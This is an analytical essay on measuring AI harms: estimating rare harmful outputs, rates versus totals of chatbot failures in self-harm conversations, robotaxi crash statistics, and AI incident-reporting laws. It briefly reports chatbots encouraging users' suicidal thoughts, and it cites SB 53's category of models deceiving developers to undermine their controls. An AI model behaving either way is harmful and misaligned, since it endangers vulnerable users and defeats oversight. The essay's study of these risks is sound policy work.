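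Abraham and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to disclose near misses by offering them liability protection or credit with regulators. This would make companies more likely to report near misses, so a rise in reports might be a good sign. They also point out that milder incidents may precede serious ones. That seems likely for AI agents that delete data, since small losses probably come before large ones. It is less certain for a weapon built with a chatbot's help, because the first sign of trouble might be the attack.

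### Estimating rare outputs

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when it almost never appears. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* why testing one answer per prompt is not enough. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with one answer but reached only 64% with 10,000, so the single-answer test did not show a difference between the two models.

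Sampling 10,000 answers per request is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. They made an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from it, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model would have been a thousandth as likely to write each of them. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is (50 × 0.001) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one that is harmful. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

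The estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely produces a type of harm that the original sometimes does. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so outside auditors can't use it on a closed model without the company's help. Each estimate covers only one wording of a request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

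They used extreme value theory to get from individual requests to a whole deployment. This is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. The researchers predicted the average and worst-case risk for untested requests from the riskiest requests in a small test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) had already used the same idea to forecast how risk grows as a model receives more requests. It argues that such forecasts could extend to billions of requests, far too many to test directly.

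These forecasts are reliable only if future requests resemble past ones and the test set contains enough risky requests to show how the extremes behave. The 2025 paper acknowledges both conditions and proposes updating forecasts with data from real use. Updating should work reasonably well for familiar failures, such as a chatbot that occasionally explains how to write a scam email. It is much less reliable for a catastrophe that depends on something new, such as an agent gaining access to equipment that earlier versions could not control, because no request in the test set would have involved that equipment.

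## Whether to judge by the rate or by total harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots' failure rate in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell from 60% to 33% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Whether chatbots improved overall depends on how reliable those estimates are and on whether the rate or the total is the right measure.

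### Separate estimates of harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a question that specifies four things: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For self-harm, the subject was conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity was a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe was a calendar year. Changing any of these changes the answer. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot would have a far smaller count and a different denominator.

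The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is a direct figure from an authoritative source, such as crash reports filed with a regulator. Tier 2 combines several partial sources, and tier 3 is a range from experts. Tier 4 means the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The conclusion gets the confidence level of the weaker estimate.

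The direction of each trend determines one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Total harm is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure, so it must rise in the "escalating" case and fall in the "receding" case. In the other two cases, exposure and harm per exposure move in opposite directions, so total harm could rise or fall. Mengesha and colleagues warn that total harm can be large and growing in the "mitigating" case, though a reader who sees only that label could easily assume that fewer people are being harmed.

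If the analyst can't estimate a trend, or can't tell its direction, the question is "unclassifiable". Three of the five questions that Mengesha and colleagues worked through ended this way: data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Only a few of these wrongful arrests are documented each year, and nobody has a full record of how often state and local police run facial recognition searches, so any rate would have been a guess.

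### How firm is the self-harm estimate?

Mengesha and colleagues calculated the self-harm figures month by month. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. For every month, they assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which was OpenAI's figure from October 2025. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad responses, using 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

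Their text gives the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which has the division upside down. The correct calculation is:

(4 ÷ 2.4) / (12 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.56

Harm here is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so exposure cancels out of the rate. The fall in the rate from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from the assumed quality of the responses, and better web traffic data would not make it more certain.

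The response figures come from OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult conversations. If ordinary conversations fail a tenth as often as difficult ones in both years, the totals shrink to 240,000 and 400,000 but the trend stays the same. If older models already handled ordinary conversations well, the true rate may have fallen much less. OpenAI separately estimated that its October update made bad responses on self-harm 65% less common, which roughly matches the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. Mengesha and colleagues offer no similar check on the larger drop from 60% to 20% in August.

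They also treat ChatGPT as representative of every chatbot, although its share of use was falling toward 60%. If competitors had handled a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 and, unlike ChatGPT, still failed in 60% of them, the overall rate would have been about 42% and the total about 5 million instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen, but the increase in total harm would have been more than 50% larger. Companion apps such as Character.AI are the most worrying omission, because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users.

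Calendar years hide another part of the story. Interpolating the user numbers and applying the same assumptions gives these rough weekly figures:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US users a week | 70 million | 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations a week | 105,000 | 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations a week | 63,000 | 144,000 | 29,000 |

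Under these assumptions, weekly failures more than doubled by July and then fell to less than half their level a year earlier. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by December both the rate and the total were well below their earlier levels. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals within a period.

They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and draw random values accordingly. By their formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. They divide the difference, roughly 68%, among the four trajectories and call the rest unclassifiable. The 58.6% weight they put on "mitigating" is therefore not the chance that the rate fell.

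The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although one is a multiple of the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out. By a rough calculation, allowing for this would raise the weight on "mitigating" to about 80%. But the factors of 2 and 1.5 are judgments, so both percentages support little more than the conclusion that a fall is more likely than a rise.

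Incident databases were little help. A language model that searched the AI Incident Database for matching cases estimated two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 estimate came from two composite entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's decision to publish an exposure figure therefore helped make recorded harm appear to rise several thousandfold.

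### The argument for the rate

The main argument for judging a system by its rate has three premises:

1. How safe a system is depends on how it behaves when somebody uses it.
2. The number of users doesn't change that behavior.
3. Total harm grows with the number of users even when the behavior stays the same.

A rise in total harm therefore doesn't show that a system has become less safe. This holds for a person choosing between two chatbots, who wants to know what is likely to happen in their own conversations.

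A failure rate measured before a system expands may not hold afterwards, because expansion can change the conditions the system faces. A chatbot that spreads from programmers to lonely teenagers gets different requests, and a robotaxi company that expands may enter streets that are harder to drive. Some failures also happen only at scale. Fifty robotaxis stalled at the same junction could block an ambulance, while a single stalled car is a nuisance.

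Rates are also fairer to large providers. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 of its 100 million users in a year. If its maker split into ten equal companies that all ran the same chatbot, each would harm 100 people. A regulator who ranked companies by total harm would see ten fairly safe companies instead of one dangerous one, although the chatbot still harmed 1,000 people. This is a good reason not to rank companies by totals, but it doesn't settle whether 1,000 victims is acceptable.

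### The argument for the total

People who prefer totals can start from what a company owes its victims:

1. A company owes something to each person its product wrongly harms.
2. Other people's safe use does nothing for that person.
3. A lower rate among many more users can leave more people harmed.

A company may therefore be responsible for more harm than before even though its rate has fallen. If a chatbot encourages a child to attempt suicide, the millions of conversations that went well do not make up for the harm to that child's family.

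This argument doesn't show that a company should have stayed small. A vaccine with a rare side effect injures more people as more people receive it, but few would conclude that doctors should stop at the first thousand patients. The argument does support helping and compensating each victim, and total harm is the right figure for estimating how much help and compensation the company should provide.

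Another argument for judging by total harm is that companies are responsible for the foreseeable results of their choices, including the choice to expand. A company that knows its failure rate can foresee roughly how many failures a larger launch will cause. In the self-harm estimates, the 12 million relevant conversations of 2025 would have produced 7.2 million failures at the 2024 failure rate. Growth in use added 4.8 million failures, and better responses prevented 3.2 million. Judging by the rate alone credits the companies for the better responses but ignores the failures added by growth.

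To keep the total from rising, the rate has to fall at least as fast as exposure grows:

new rate ≤ old rate × (old exposure ÷ new exposure)

Exposure tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate would have had to fall from 60% to 20% to keep total harm from rising. A company could make it a rule that total harm must not rise, and delay a launch until its safeguards were good enough to meet that rule.

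The weak point is the assumption that the added failures would not have happened without the expansion. If OpenAI had turned new users away, some would have taken the same problems to another chatbot, perhaps a worse one. The expansion's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which neither the rate nor the total measures by itself.

### Robotaxi crashes by count and by mile

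Self-driving cars are a better test because miles are a natural measure of exposure and companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. They also repeat NHTSA's cautions that early reports can be incomplete and that several reports may describe one crash.

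The mileage is an estimate because most companies don't publish theirs. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the total by scaling up the miles of Waymo, the largest US operator, using the average of its share of industry miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using crash reports this way assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as the other companies, which is one of the things a rate is meant to measure. Using only one of the shares would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, depending on the share, and both are below the 2024 rate.

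A change in the reporting rules is harder to dismiss. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's account of its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Some of the fall from 9.4 to 5.4 may therefore reflect fewer reportable scrapes. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in the crash trend as high but don't discuss this change.

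Waymo has more reported crashes than Tesla's robotaxis but a lower crash rate. In October 2025, ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* compared 1,267 reported Waymo crashes with 4 by Tesla's robotaxis, which then carried human safety monitors. Four months later, EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported 14 Tesla crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. The most recent figures are in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. It used NHTSA data to count 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 24 of them without a monitor in the car.

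| Fleet | Source | Reported crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to October 2025 | ArenaEV | 1,267 | 125 million | 10 |
| Tesla with monitors, to October 2025 | ArenaEV | 4 | 250,000 | 16 |
| Tesla, to early 2026 | EVXL | 14 | About 800,000 | 18 |
| Tesla without monitors, to September 2026 | Motorhead | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 |

Waymo's crash count in October 2025 was more than 300 times Tesla's, but Tesla crashed more often per mile. Tesla's four crashes were too few to show a real difference between the rates. Even with 24 crashes, the 95% range for Tesla's driverless rate runs from about 8 to 18 crashes per million miles, which includes Waymo's rate of 10.

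Waymo's rate of 10 crashes per million miles is probably too high for a fair comparison. It divides all of Waymo's crashes, apparently including those with a human at the wheel, by driverless miles alone, and many of the crashes date from before the 2025 amendment. If Waymo accounted for 68% of the 1,021 reports in 2025, it had about 690 crashes in roughly 120 million miles, or 5.8 per million. Tesla's driverless cars would then crash about twice as often as Waymo's. This comparison relies on several approximations, and a firmer one would require Tesla to publish its mileage by month and city.

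Tesla's own trend also depends on whether crashes are counted per month or per mile. Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from 3 a month between May and July 2026 to 9 in August and 6 in September, and says that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles. But Tesla put its unsupervised total at just over 380,000 miles in July, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If that figure and Motorhead's 2 million count the same kind of driving, about three quarters or more of the miles came in August and September, along with 15 of the 24 crashes. Crashes per mile would then have fallen by roughly half as monthly crashes rose. With so few crashes, chance could explain much of that fall, but the figures don't support the claim that the driverless cars became more dangerous per mile.

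### What counts as a crash

According to Fox Business, Tesla also said that those 380,000 miles included no "notable" safety incident. Its head of AI software said that in the reported incidents, other road users had hit stationary Teslas. The first claim is compatible with Motorhead's count of three crashes a month, because Tesla can decide what is notable. If a company defines a category and outsiders can't check it, a rate based on that category is no better than a count.

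Many reported crashes are trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists crashes in which the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, made contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph and hit a pothole at 5 mph. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes involved cars under human supervision, so the total doesn't describe driverless cars alone. Minor crashes also inflate Waymo's count. According to Waymo, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects.

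To make the data comparable with police records, IIHS researchers went through the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% qualified. Of those, 89 involved Waymo cars, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Waymo again had the highest count, but no other company had published its mileage, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Cruise or Zoox crashed more often per mile than Waymo.

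Remote driving also complicates the count. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was steering, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Someone judging the software's driving might leave these crashes out, since a human caused the impact. But the remote operator is part of the service, so a rate meant to describe the risk to passengers or pedestrians has to include them.

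A similar question is whether to count crashes that others caused. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel, not an error by the driving software. Excluding crashes that others caused would give a fairer view of the software, but someone would have to assign blame in every case. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers avoids that problem by including crashes regardless of fault for both groups.

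Injury crashes matter more than scrapes and are less open to dispute. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among Tesla's driverless cars. If there were no others, Tesla's rate would be about 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% range from 0.01 to 2.8. Tesla's driverless cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show which company has the lower injury crash rate.

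### Which human drivers to compare with

EVXL reports that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and nearly nine times as often by an NHTSA benchmark of one every 500,000 miles. The larger multiple seems to compare a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes, and a typical US crash involves 1.8 vehicles. According to Waymo, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure, which reduces the multiple from nearly nine to about five.

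Even that is too high if it compares every bump by a robotaxi with only the human crashes that reach the police. The IIHS study has a better baseline. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its rates as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. At that rate, human drivers would have about 8 such crashes in the nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's driverless cars covered. Tesla's cars had 24 crashes, so they did worse than humans if more than about a third of those were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. IIHS's share of 22% is lower than that, but it comes from other companies under the older rules, and the share is probably higher now that companies report fewer scrapes. Tesla's robotaxis may therefore be less safe than humans, as Motorhead's title claims, but this is unproven.

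Waymo's reported advantage over human drivers shrinks but remains if the human baseline counts only crashes reported to the police. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, who had 3.77 per million miles. The human rate includes an upward adjustment for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be about 74%.

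Waymo also weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, because a car downtown faces more hazards than one in a suburb, but it can change the result substantially. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The studies also cover different severities and periods, so the weighting can't be the only reason for the gap. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though from a small sample.

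Another limit is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the transport researcher David Zipper as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was safer than an equivalent human one. The IIHS study, published in July, provides strong evidence that Waymo's trips are safer on average. But its baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and no public data exist for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver.

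### What people would otherwise have used

Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that an AI system prevents by replacing something else. If r is the system's rate of harm, b the rate for what it replaces, s the share of its use that replaces it, and E its exposure, then:

net harm = E × (r − s × b)

This assumes that the remaining use replaces something harmless or nothing. For Waymo, E is 271.3 million miles, r is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and b is 3.77. If every Waymo mile replaced one driven by an average human, there were roughly 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, a net reduction of about 840.

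Not every Waymo mile replaces a mile of ordinary driving, because some riders would have walked or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. Waymo has no net effect on injuries when the share of its miles that replace ordinary driving equals its injury rate divided by the human rate. That share is about 18%, or 26% without the adjustment for unreported human crashes. Waymo therefore reduces injuries if more than about a quarter of its miles replace ordinary driving, which seems very likely for a taxi service. If so, its growth probably prevents injuries overall, even as the number in crashes involving its own cars rises.

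Even if Waymo's cars reduce injuries overall, the people they injure still have claims against the company. Many of them would have had no accident if a human had been driving that day, while the people who were spared an injury will never know it. Waymo can owe compensation to the people its cars injure and still be right to expand so that others are spared.

The alternative also changes as better products appear. If a passenger takes a Tesla robotaxi instead of a Waymo, the crash rate to compare against, b, is Waymo's rather than the human rate. Tesla's robotaxis could then be safer than human drivers and still add crashes by drawing passengers away from a safer competitor.

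Nobody knows b or s for chatbots and self-harm. Someone who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts might otherwise have called a crisis line, searched the web, confided in a friend or told no one. If most would have told no one, the 8 million conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimate went well in 2025 may have prevented more harm than the other 4 million caused. If many would have called a crisis line, chatbots could have made things worse even at a much lower failure rate. A survey asking people in recovery whom they had talked to, and whom they would have turned to otherwise, would provide some of the missing information, though it would miss those who died.

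## What reporting laws require companies to disclose

Companies hold most of the exposure figures that outsiders lack, and a law could require them to publish those figures. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions and mileage. Newer AI incident laws in the European Union, California and New York mainly require companies to report individual events to regulators, and those reports usually stay confidential.

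| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
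| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | As for Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
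| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A few frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of these rules requires a company to state in its incident report how many people used the system or how many conversations it handled. A regulator could still ask for these figures on its reporting form or in an investigation.

### High-risk systems in the EU

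The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms in the table, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The European Commission's official text of *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The provider has at most 15 days after it or the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.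 All of these periods start with awareness of the incident, so no deadline applies to a harm that nobody notices.

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, moved to August 2, 2028.

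The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it probably doesn't require any reports before December 2027, though this isn't explicit in the amended law. Older systems may be exempt for longer. Cooley explains that a product already on the market can stay there without additional obligations if its design doesn't materially change.

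The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes that serious harm to health in the definition includes a hospital stay, a serious psychological illness, and a temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function. Indirect harm counts too, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors.

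A count of Article 73 reports would leave out many serious failures. Under this article, providers of AI in medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU law covers deaths and injuries. The article does not cover cars or aircraft at all, so the count would not include a pedestrian killed by a robotaxi in Berlin.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues object that reports under the Act go to different bodies and that nobody has a mandate to combine them. But the Commission should receive nearly all of them, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident. It could therefore publish a total, but Article 73 does not require it to.

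### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the most advanced models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* includes the law's definition of this risk, which can be based on models' significant impact on the EU market "due to their reach". How much a model is used can therefore help determine whether its company has to report incidents, even though the reports don't have to mention usage.

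The article has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

The Code sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, a company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

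The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause and include any related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

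The number of reports can differ greatly from the number of incidents. An incident that takes a year to resolve could produce a first report, 13 updates and a final report. A company may also combine several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticizes the Commission's form for general-purpose models because it has no clear field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. Anyone who counted the forms without matching them to incidents could count the same incident 15 times. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form for Article 73, has such a field.

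That draft form also asks when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the company realized it had to report it. A regulator could use these dates to work out how long a failure went unnoticed.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

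- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

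The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the office covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Starting in 2027, the office must send the governor and the legislature an anonymized annual summary. This summary could become an official incident count for frontier AI in California, but the reports it draws on won't contain the figures needed to calculate a rate.

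New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues describe both state laws as narrower than the EU's, because they apply to only a few developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither law requires companies to publish their incident reports.

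### Thresholds, repairs and denominators

The incident reports these laws require mostly give counts of severe events without a denominator. The laws generally set deadlines for telling a regulator about an incident but not for fixing the problem. Each of these points has exceptions.

Some events are reportable even if they haven't hurt anyone. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, and SB 53 covers some deception by models even if no harm follows. Whether an event is reportable can also depend on how many people it affects. The Commission's draft would make breaches of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people from certain groups. To decide whether to report such errors, a company would need to know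 how many identifications the system made, because it can't otherwise judge whether the errors are frequent.

The reporting deadlines do little to limit how long a company can take to repair its system. Suppose a fault in a general-purpose model contributes to a death on day 0, and the company learns of the model's involvement on day 90. It reports by day 100, sends updates every four weeks, fixes the fault on day 400 and files its final report by day 460. The company has met every reporting deadline in the Code, although the fault lasted at least 400 days. It might still have broken its separate commitment to keep systemic risks acceptable, but that commitment sets no repair deadline.

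The rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring prompt repair. Article 73 requires providers to investigate without delay and take corrective action, and Article 20 requires immediate corrective action when a system doesn't comply with the Act. National authorities must also take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing a product, within seven days of receiving a report, but this deadline doesn't cover the provider's repair.

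Article 73 could delay a repair. During an investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates among these changes. A company that wants to restore an older version within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would have to notify the authorities first if the system were high-risk. The delay should be short, because the first report can be incomplete.

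The missing denominator is a weakness of the incident reports more than of the AI Act as a whole. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, which could include failure rates. The Omnibus made these data less likely to be comparable. The original law required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Now the Commission only has to issue guidance that includes a template, by September 2027.

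The Code also requires monitoring after release. It suggests methods such as collecting user feedback and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy, but it doesn't require a failure rate. It lists the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. Companies must describe to the AI Office how people have used a model, but they could do so with a paragraph about typical uses, without giving total usage. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the Code specifies how to analyze the monitoring data.

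The AI Office could fill some of this gap by asking a company how many conversations its AI system has each month and calculating the rate of reported serious incidents per conversation. That rate would still depend on how many incidents the company noticed. Writing about healthcare in April 2026, Santoro said that no major regulator had a method for turning counts of AI-related harms into rates.

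### What platforms publish under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish far more numbers. Most platforms within its scope must issue a transparency report at least once a year, and the largest must do so every six months. Since July 2025, they have had to collect their data according to a common template, which asks for three kinds of figures:

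- **Volumes:** orders from authorities, notices about illegal content, the platform's own moderation decisions, complaints and reversed decisions
- **Handling times:** the median time taken to act on notices and to decide complaints, among others
- **Error rates:** indicators of how accurate automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong, which the largest platforms must break down by language

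The DSA requires platforms to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, but it doesn't require them to estimate prevalence, as YouTube and Meta do voluntarily. Dividing removals by users doesn't give a failure rate, since the result could fall because people posted less illegal material or because the platform left more of it up.

An error rate can also leave out the failures that users see. Suppose software removes a million posts, 20,000 of them wrongly, and misses another 500,000 that break the rules. If the platform calculates its error rate from removals alone, the rate is 2% however many posts the software misses. To find the missed posts, the platform would have to sample what remains on the site, as YouTube does for its violative view rate.

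The DSA's handling times for notices have the same limitation as Snap's one-minute median, because they are measured only from when a notice is received. But the public can track these figures across reports, which it can't do with confidential reports under the AI Act.

### A million mild harms and one death

Suppose a chatbot running on one of the most advanced models recommends a useless stomach remedy to a million people in Europe and the United States, and most of them feel slightly unwell for a day. In a second case, the same chatbot encourages one user's suicidal thoughts over several weeks, and the user dies.

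| Rule | Mild harm to a million people | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No, if the chatbot isn't high-risk | No, for the same reason |
| Article 55 and the Code | Probably not | Probably yes, within 10 days |
| SB 53 | No | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Probably not |
| DSA transparency report | Probably not | Probably not |

Article 73 would usually cover neither case. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission puts chatbots and AI companions in a category below high-risk systems, where users must be told that they are talking to a machine. The DSA's moderation figures cover material that users provide, so they would probably leave out a chatbot's private answers.

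If the chatbot were high-risk, for example because hospitals used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the provider would have to report the death within 10 days. If the chatbot were also a medical device, the rules for devices would apply instead.

The million mild cases would be harder to classify. A day of stomach trouble might count as a "temporary" impairment of a bodily function, and a footnote in the Commission's draft says judgments of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale. But most of the draft's other examples of harm to health are much worse, such as life-threatening illness. The draft lists public health among people's collective interests, so the million cases might also be a widespread infringement, but the draft requires a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well.

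Even a mild harm can have severe results for a few people. If one in 100,000 of those who took the remedy went to hospital, there would be ten hospital stays. Under the Commission's draft, each would be a serious harm, and the Code would require the company to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The company might never learn this, since few patients would tell a doctor that a chatbot had recommended the remedy. If all ten came to light in the same week, the company could cover them in a single report, which would have to describe the affected group but would not have to mention the million people who received the advice.

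For the single death, the main uncertainty is causation. The Code applies if the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the death, or if the company suspects this with reasonable likelihood. Under the draft on Article 73, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident, which is very difficult to determine for a suicide. The company makes the first judgment, often with the conversation but little knowledge of the person's life. The more natural reading of the Code is that one death is enough, because its deadline refers to "a death of a person". But the Code also calls for interpretation in light of systemic risk, so the company could argue that one suicide isn't systemic and falls outside it.

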